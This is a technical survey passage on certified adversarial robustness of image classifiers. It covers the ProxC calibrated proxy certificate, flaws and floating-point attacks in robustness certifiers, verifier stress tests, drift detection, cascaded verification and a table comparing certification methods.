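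A classical result by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of samples needed. For a single lower limit, about 4,600 random points give 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of further random points will fall below the smallest value observed. This guarantee is useful against noise, but an attacker will look for the points that the sample missed.

Random sampling can miss much of the range. Suppose a unit adds up 784 pixel changes, each between −ε and ε. An attacker can raise the sum to 784ε, but the largest sum among 10,000 uniformly random points is typically about 62ε, or 8% of that limit.

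Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to bound how far the true limit may lie beyond the sampled one. They conclude that the limits hold throughout the perturbation set with high probability. In the example, though, a correction would have to make the range more than 12 times wider using only values near the middle. For inputs with many dimensions, it is safer to treat the result as evidence about random disturbances than as a certificate against an attacker.

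The paper reports tests of PT-LiRPA on classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR images. With at least 99% confidence, PT-LiRPA certified robustness to changes up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN did, up to 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing did, and up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did. It also gave answers for some problems from the verification competition that the leading exact verifiers had left undecided. The paper presents PT-LiRPA as a supplement to formal verification for such cases.

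### ProxC: a cheap test with a limited failure rate

The marginal guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues comes from ProxC (proxy certificate), a method that avoids most of the sampling in randomized smoothing. A failure, or false approval, means approving an image whose prediction an attack has changed.

The cheap test, or proxy, adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves if the highest class score exceeds a threshold λ. Calibration chooses λ as follows:

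1. Collect n images from the same source as the future clean inputs. They need no labels, but must not come from the network's training set.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image at the desired radius r. An attack cannot change the prediction for an image that passes, so only the other images can lead to failures.
3. Add noise once to every image and record the highest class score.
4. Replace the target failure rate α with a stricter rate that allows for attacks: α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).
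5. Count a calibration failure whenever the proxy would approve an image that has no smoothing certificate. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + failures)/(n + 1) ≤ α′.

The last step is conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average error below a target. The added 1 counts the unseen future image as a failure. This is enough because the future image and the calibration images come from the same source, so each was equally likely to be the unseen one.

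For example, let n = 1,000, α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. Then r/σ = 0.28 and the stricter rate is Φ(−1.645 − 0.28) = 2.71%. At most 26 calibration failures are allowed, because 26 failures give a fraction of 27/1,001 = 2.70%, while 27 give 28/1,001 = 2.80%, which exceeds the stricter rate. Without the correction for attacks, the limit would be 49.

In use, the system predicts by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the image and runs the proxy on one more. If the proxy rejects the image, the system can abstain or fall back on the full smoothing certificate.

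### Why the correction covers attacked images

Suppose the proxy approves a noisy copy of a clean image with probability β. The smoothing argument applies to this decision just as it does to a class label, so an attack of length r can raise the probability to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ).

With r/σ = 0.28, an attack can raise a β of 2% to at most 3.8%, and a β of 50% to at most 61%. Each image has a different β, and calibration controls only the average. That is enough because the formula is concave in β, so for a given average, the total increase is largest when every image has the same β. If the average over clean images is at most 2.71%, then the average over attacked images is at most 5%. These averages count an image that passes the smoothing certificate as having a β of zero, since approving it cannot cause a failure.

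The full smoothing certificate can itself be wrong with probability 0.1%, which raises the guaranteed limit from 5% to 5.1%.

The proof works for the highest class score, which the paper gives as its first example of a proxy. The detailed algorithm instead uses the score of the class that the majority vote predicts, which the proof does not cover. Suppose 55% of the noisy copies of a clean image get the label "cat" with a score of 0.6, and 45% get "dog" with a score of 0.99. With λ = 0.9, calibration uses only the "cat" score and never counts a failure. A small attack can make "dog" the majority label, and the proxy then approves more than half the time. An implementation should therefore calibrate on the highest score, whichever class it belongs to. In use, the system can also require that class to match the prediction, since this can only add rejections.

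The guarantee also requires fresh noise that the attacker can't predict, and it covers only one attempt per image. If the proxy approves a particular attacked image 5% of the time, an attacker who can submit it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one approval, so the operator should limit retries.

### ProxC on ImageNet

The table shows results for ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and a 5% target. "Uncertified approvals" are images that the proxy approved but full smoothing did not certify, as a share of all images. The last three columns give the number of network runs per image, including those for the majority vote.

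| Radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Uncertified approvals | Runs, smoothing | Runs, ProxC alone | Runs, ProxC with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 2,000 | 51 | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 2,000 | 51 | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 2,000 | 51 | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 2,000 | 51 | 1,512 |

At a radius of 0.14, ProxC alone takes 39 times less computation than smoothing and approves four fifths as many images. At 0.5, it approves only about half as many. With the fallback, ProxC covers at least as many images as smoothing, but it cuts computation by a factor of 3.8 at best, and by 1.3 at radius 0.5. The fallback figures do not quite match the rest of the table. At 0.14, they use a proxy rejection rate of 39.9%, but the approval rate of 56.1% implies a rejection rate of 43.9%, which would take about 907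 runs.

The approval rate falls quickly as the radius grows because the stricter rate α′ shrinks quickly. At a radius of 0.5, α′ is only 0.41%, so calibration needs at least 244 images before the proxy can approve anything. At a radius of 0.75, calibration would need about 1,200 images. The experiments used 200 to 500, so the proxy rejected everything at that radius.

A variant called ProxC-H uses more computation during calibration. It estimates β for each calibration image from 20,000 noisy copies and corrects each value separately, instead of correcting the average. With a vision transformer and a diffusion denoiser, ProxC-H raised the approval rate at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%. At radius 0.75, where the standard version approved nothing, ProxC-H approved 38.9%. Full smoothing certified 68.4% and 59.8% at these radii.

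At a radius of 0.14, ResNet-50 correctly classifies and ProxC approves 48.5% of ImageNet images. The largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2%, but it provides a separate proof for each certified image in a single run, and Zargarbashi and colleagues caution against comparing the figures directly. Full smoothing with ResNet-50 reached 56.1%, also with a guarantee for each certified image, so ProxC needs less computation than smoothing partly because its guarantee is weaker.

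### What an approval says about one image

The 5% limit applies to wrong approvals as a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of images, as it did at radius 0.5, the limit would still hold if about one in six approvals were wrong.

The risk also varies by class. In a CIFAR-10 test at radius 0.12, 6% of approvals were for images without a smoothing certificate. The figure was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. Approvals with scores just above the threshold were much riskier than those with the highest scores. Setting a separate threshold for each class would even out the risk across classes, but requires a larger calibration set.

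The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the result also varies with the set used. In CIFAR-10 tests at radius zero, the rate of uncertified approvals averaged 5.0% with either 100 or 1,000 calibration images. Its standard deviation across calibration sets was 2.3 percentage points with 100 images and 0.7 with 1,000. A single set of 100 could easily give a rate of 7%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a failure rate well below the limit when they attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break randomized smoothing. At a radius of 0.12, the proxy approved 44.9% of the attacked images, and the rate of false approvals was 0.7%. A stronger attack might raise that rate, but the proof limits its average to 5%.

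ProxC-A, the variant that needs the least computation, requires only one run per image because it uses the same noisy copy for both the label and the approval. It also needs no smoothing certificates during calibration. However, its guarantee applies to a label that can change between runs, so it does not certify a fixed prediction.

### Probably approximately global robustness

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) certifies the whole classifier rather than individual inputs. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, it guarantees that an input classified with confidence above κ has, with high probability, a robust radius of at least ρ.

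A simple test can support such a statement for one value of κ fixed in advance. Suppose an operator draws 1,000 random inputs with confidence above κ, and a sound verifier certifies a radius of ρ for all of them. The operator can then be 99.9% sure that at most 0.7% of such inputs have a robust radius below ρ. "Probably" refers to the 99.9%, and "approximately" to the 0.7% of exceptions. Trying many values of κ and reporting the best one requires a correction for multiple tests.

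This statement is about clean inputs. An attacker may be able to alter an image to make the network give a wrong label with high confidence, so high confidence on a received image does not show that the image is safe. ProxC's correction accounts for such attacks, and it gives a failure rate for approvals but does not relate confidence to a radius.

### Future inputs must resemble the calibration set

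ProxC's guarantee holds only if future clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The attacker can change each image within the radius but cannot choose which clean images arrive.

A change in the mix of images can break the guarantee even if no one attacks the network. Suppose half of all night-time photographs would lead to a false approval and no other images would. If 1% of the calibration images are night-time photographs, the failure rate is 0.5%. If their share rises to 20% in winter, the failure rate rises to 10%, twice the 5% target. The operator can recalibrate on recent clean images without labelling them, but must compute the full smoothing certificate for each one.

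Distributionally robust certificates bound the average loss under every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance is the average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, a shift of size s raises the average loss by at most Ls. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound that also works for losses with no finite Lipschitz constant. If g(t) is the most that the loss at any data point can rise when the point moves a distance t, the bound on the increase is the value at s of the lowest concave curve that never falls below g. Suppose every image in a dataset is correctly classified and has a certified radius of 0.5. A shift of size 0.1 can then raise the error rate by at most 0.1/0.5 = 20 percentage points, by moving a fifth of the images just far enough to change their predicted labels.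 Because the curve depends on the most fragile data point, a single image with a radius of 0.01 would make this bound useless, even though that image hardly affects the average. The guarantee covers only the average loss, not any individual prediction.

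## Check a certificate and choose between methods

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by raising users' expectations. When deciding how far to rely on a network's certificate, it makes sense to start with the checks that require only a careful reading of the claim, because a proof about the wrong attack is not worth recomputing.

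### Does the perturbation set match the threat?

Few real attackers are limited to exactly the changes in a certified Euclidean or maximum-change ball. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe these perturbation sets as too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong, because few attackers have complete control over every pixel. Mangal and colleagues still defend robustness to these small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses.

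A quick calculation often shows whether a certificate is relevant. Brightening every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one grey level is a Euclidean change of 388/255, or about 1.52. A certificate at radius 36/255 covers less than a tenth of that distance, so it does not protect against even this slight change in brightness. A user concerned about stickers needs a certificate for patches.

The word "certified" can also refer to training, testing or deployment. Mangal and colleagues note that a developer may train a network to minimize a bound on its worst-case loss, measure certified accuracy on a test set, or have the deployed system check every input and abstain when the check fails. Only the check in the deployed system gives a guarantee for the image being classified.

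### Is the guarantee pointwise or marginal?

A reader can tell a pointwise guarantee from a marginal one by checking whether it still holds when the attacker also chooses which clean image to alter. Only the pointwise guarantee does, because the attacker can break a marginal one by looking for images on which the method fails.

### Is it the same network, with the same preprocessing?

A certificate applies to one set of weights and one rule for turning scores into a prediction. If an engineer rounds the weights to 8 bits to save memory, the result is a different network. The old proof is still usable if rounding changes no score by more than η anywhere in the perturbation set. The predicted class's lead then shrinks by at most 2η, so the certifier can subtract 2η from the margin. Without such a bound, the rounded network needs new certificates.

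Preprocessing can change the meaning of the radius. Many systems divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, every change becomes four times as large, so a radius of 0.5 at the network's input corresponds to only 0.125 in the original pixels. Enlarging a 32-by-32 image to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel 49 times multiplies the Euclidean length of every change by seven, so the radius must be divided by seven to apply to the original image.

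Rounding inside a camera is harder to handle. A camera can round two almost identical scenes to images that differ by one grey level in every value, a distance of 1.52 at this size. A small certified radius therefore covers changes to the digital file but not changes to the light entering the lens.

### Do attacks succeed inside the certified radius?

The next check is to attack certified images with changes smaller than their certified radii. No such attack can succeed against a correct deterministic certificate, so one success proves an error in the theorem, the code or the setup. With randomized smoothing and an allowed error of 0.1% per image, about 10 false certificates in 10,000 would not be surprising.

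A certificate may be wrong even if every attack fails. Standard attacks can easily miss a certified radius that is slightly too large, because the adversarial examples then lie in a thin shell at the edge of the ball.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If the top two scores are 1,000.00004 and 1,000.00002, the computer rounds the first up to about 1,000.00006 and the second down to 1,000. It then computes a margin of about 0.00006 instead of 0.00002, which makes the certified radius about three times too large.

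Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, built an attack that exploits such errors. It moves the image towards the decision boundary by almost exactly the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. It succeeded on over 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against a linear digit classifier and up to 15% against a neural network for digits. For these figures, they measured the length of the change with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used a rigorous upper bound on that length instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

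Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a sound fix, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues could still find attacks within some radii after reducing them by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which GPUPoly also uses. In the example above, this method would give a lower limit on the margin of about −0.00006, so the certifier would correctly not issue a certificate.

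### Norm estimates and ordinary bugs

Some errors are far larger. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in a certifier that Leino and co-authors published for networks with small Lipschitz constants.

The most damaging flaw was in power iteration, which already approaches a layer's norm from below. After each step, the code rescales a vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which avoids dividing by zero. If the layer's weights are tiny, the 10⁻⁹ is much larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the norm estimate is far too small.

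Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary digit classifier. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images.

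Another bug was that the code left out every class that shared the top score when it compared the predicted class with its rivals. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the code certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was that floating-point rounding turned the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights into zero, so the code again certified everything.

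A test that halves one layer, doubles the next and checks that the certificates stay the same would have exposed the power-iteration bug. For a linear classifier with two classes, the exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so a developer can also check that the code rejects a slightly larger radius.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. The program computes each network's Lipschitz bounds once, using Gram iteration, which approaches the norms from above. The program uses exact fractions, truncates them to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the truncation error to the result. Checking each output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

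| Network | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Loss compared with the unverified code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

The verified code certified almost as many images as the unverified code on these normally scaled networks. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the network is a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, the only kind the program handles. Convolutional layers are left for future work.

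The proof also has gaps. It assumes a few standard facts about matrices. It also describes the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, so a rounding error in the network's own scores could still produce a false certificate.

### Stress tests with known answers

Developers of larger verifiers usually test them on networks whose true robustness is unknown. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents test problems with known answers. In one design, the first layers map the whole perturbation set to a single point, so the prediction is constant however complicated the later layers are. Another uses pairs of convolutional channels with the same filter output s but different biases b and c. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative when b > c, but a verifier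 that relaxes the two units separately may fail to prove it.

They ran five verifiers on 225 robust problems, with a limit of 10 minutes each:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
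| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation size was 99.9% of the exact robust radius. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, the "known" answer comes from a numerical search that found no adversarial example, which does not prove that none exists.

A false certificate of robustness is a more serious error than wrongly calling a robust network fragile, which only wastes effort. Tests on robust networks cannot reveal false certificates. Troxell and colleagues found this error using separate problems that they knew were not robust. One verifier, which they do not name, checked the possible ways for an attack to succeed one by one but kept only the last result, so it could report a network as robust if an earlier check found an attack and the last did not. Its developers have since fixed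 the bug.

### How precise is the reported accuracy?

Even with correct certificates, certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample of images. For a share p measured on n images, the 95% range is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images, because sampling takes so long. A certified accuracy of 60% on 500 images has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way, compared with about 1 point on 10,000 images.

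Comparing two methods on the same images can be more precise, because only the images on which they differ affect the gap between them. Suppose that, out of 500 images, there are 30 that only method A certifies and 10 that only method B certifies. A leads by 4 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so the lead is probably real.

Results also depend on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small residual network on each of two datasets, changing only the seed, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network. The digit classifiers' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. At a maximum change of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of images for these classifiers, with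 a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified percentage ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the size of the change.

The digit result looks less extreme when measured by radius. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so 28.9 points correspond to a difference of only about 0.001 in the change that a network can withstand. Results at several radii therefore give a fairer comparison than a single figure. Most of the Mars variation was close to the 5 points that chance alone could produce on 100 images.

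Le and Cao point out that 11 papers on certified robustness reported gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. The gains may still be real, because most of those papers concern networks trained for robustness, while Le and Cao used networks with ordinary training. But showing that one training method beats another requires several seeds for each.

Variation between random seeds does not weaken the certificate of a trained network. A developer may train several networks and keep the best, but should then measure its certified accuracy on new images. When Le and Cao split their test images in half, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars.

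### Have the inputs drifted?

Drift is mainly a problem for marginal guarantees, such as that of Zargarbashi and colleagues, which hold only while future clean inputs resemble the calibration images.

An operator can test for drift by comparing the calibration images with a recent batch. A simple test uses one number per image, such as the highest class score. For every threshold, the operator compares the share of each set that falls below it and records the largest difference, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. With 1,000 images in each set and no drift, this difference exceeds 7.3 percentage points only about 1% of the time.

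Some changes in the images don't affect the scores. To detect them, the operator can train a small classifier to tell old images from new ones and test it on images it has not seen. Without drift, its expected accuracy is 50% on a test set with equal numbers of old and new images, and with 1,000 test images it would exceed 53.7% only about 1% of the time.

Both tests can miss a small group of risky images, such as photographs taken at night. For ProxC, the most direct check is to run the full smoothing certificate on a random sample of recent clean images and count those that pass the proxy but that smoothing does not certify. For a 5% target, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, calibration limits such cases to 2.71%, or about 14 in 500 images, so finding 25 in 500 would be strong evidence of drift.

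The samples need some care:

- The guarantee concerns clean inputs, so the recent images should come from a trusted source. Attacked images could trigger a false alarm or hide real drift.
- Consecutive video frames are nearly copies of one another, so 1,000 frames may contain only a few independent scenes.
- A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 1% by 52 keeps the yearly chance below 1%.

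The input distribution may have changed even if a test detects no change. If the test signals a change, the operator can recalibrate or return to pointwise certificates.

### Run the cheap certificates first

If two methods are sound for the same network, an image is certified as soon as either succeeds. It therefore saves time to run the cheaper method first and pass on only the remaining images. If the methods take times T₁ and T₂ per image and the first certifies a share p, the average time is

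T₁ + (1 − p)T₂.

The cheap method is worth running only if T₁ is less than pT₂.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two digit classifiers with 500 hidden units, with input changes of up to 0.1. The cascade tries linear programming first, then a semidefinite relaxation that takes about five and a half hours per image. A stepwise version first solves the semidefinite problem with fewer constraints, and a faster version skips steps that add little.

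| Method | Network trained with a semidefinite bound | Network trained with a linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming alone | 42% certified | 82% certified |
| Semidefinite relaxation alone | 88%, 329 minutes | 88%, 329 minutes |
| Cascade | 88%, 191 minutes | 88%, 59 minutes |
| Stepwise cascade | 88%, 134 minutes | 88%, 42 minutes |
| Faster stepwise cascade | 88%, 111 minutes | 88%, 35 minutes |

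The savings match the formula. Linear programming takes little time and leaves 58% of the images on the first network uncertified, and 58% of 329 minutes is 191 minutes. The formula also explains why skipping a step helped. The loosest semidefinite version took 104 minutes and certified 42% of images, while the next took 152 minutes and certified 88%. Running the loosest version first saves only 42% of 152 minutes, or 64 minutes, less than the 104 it takes.

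Attacks succeeded on 12% of images for the second network, so the 88% cannot be improved. For the first network, attacks succeeded on 10%, which leaves 2% undecided. These results show that the ordering is useful, but five hours is far too long for such small networks. α,β-CROWN already works on the same principle.

A cascade's guarantee is no stronger than that of its weakest stage. If the first stage has only a marginal guarantee, as in ProxC's fallback mode, so does the whole cascade. If two stages use random sampling, their error probabilities add up. All stages must also certify the same predictions. A Lipschitz certificate for a network cannot be combined with a smoothing certificate for its majority vote, because the two classifiers may disagree.

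### Which method to choose

The choice of method depends first on the threat and on whether you can retrain the network. In the table, "Runs" is the number of times the network runs for one image.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost per input | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a built-in Lipschitz bound | Control over training | Pointwise, deterministic | 1 run | New systems that need certificates in real time |
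| Linear bound propagation | Weights and architecture | Pointwise, deterministic | Milliseconds to minutes | Existing networks of moderate size, or the first stage of a cascade |
| Local Lipschitz bounds | Weights and limits on the units near the input | Pointwise, deterministic | A new set of norms for each input | Small existing networks with a loose global bound |
| Branch and bound | Weights and architecture | Pointwise, and exact if it finishes | Seconds to many minutes | Important inputs that quicker methods cannot decide |
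| Randomized smoothing, with or without a denoiser | Only the ability to run the network on noisy inputs | Pointwise, with a small error probability | About 1,000 to 100,000 runs | Large networks that are hard to analyse or retrain |
| Small receptive fields or masks | The largest patch size and shape | Pointwise, against patches | 1 run to several hundred | Stickers and other local attacks |
| Collective certificates | Locality or a Lipschitz bound for many outputs | A limit on how many outputs one attack can change | 1 run with a Lipschitz bound, far more with smoothing | Segmentation and other tasks with many outputs |
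| Classifiers built around the data | Classes with a simple shape | Pointwise, deterministic | Very little for boxes, seconds for polyhedra | Simple data, such as digits |
| Probabilistic bounds such as PROVEN | Weights and the noise distribution | A probability under random noise, with no protection from attackers | Similar to linear bound propagation | Sensor noise |
| ProxC | Clean calibration images from the same source as future inputs | Marginal: a limit on the average rate of false approvals | 51 runs | Large volumes of stable inputs, where a few wrong approvals are acceptable |
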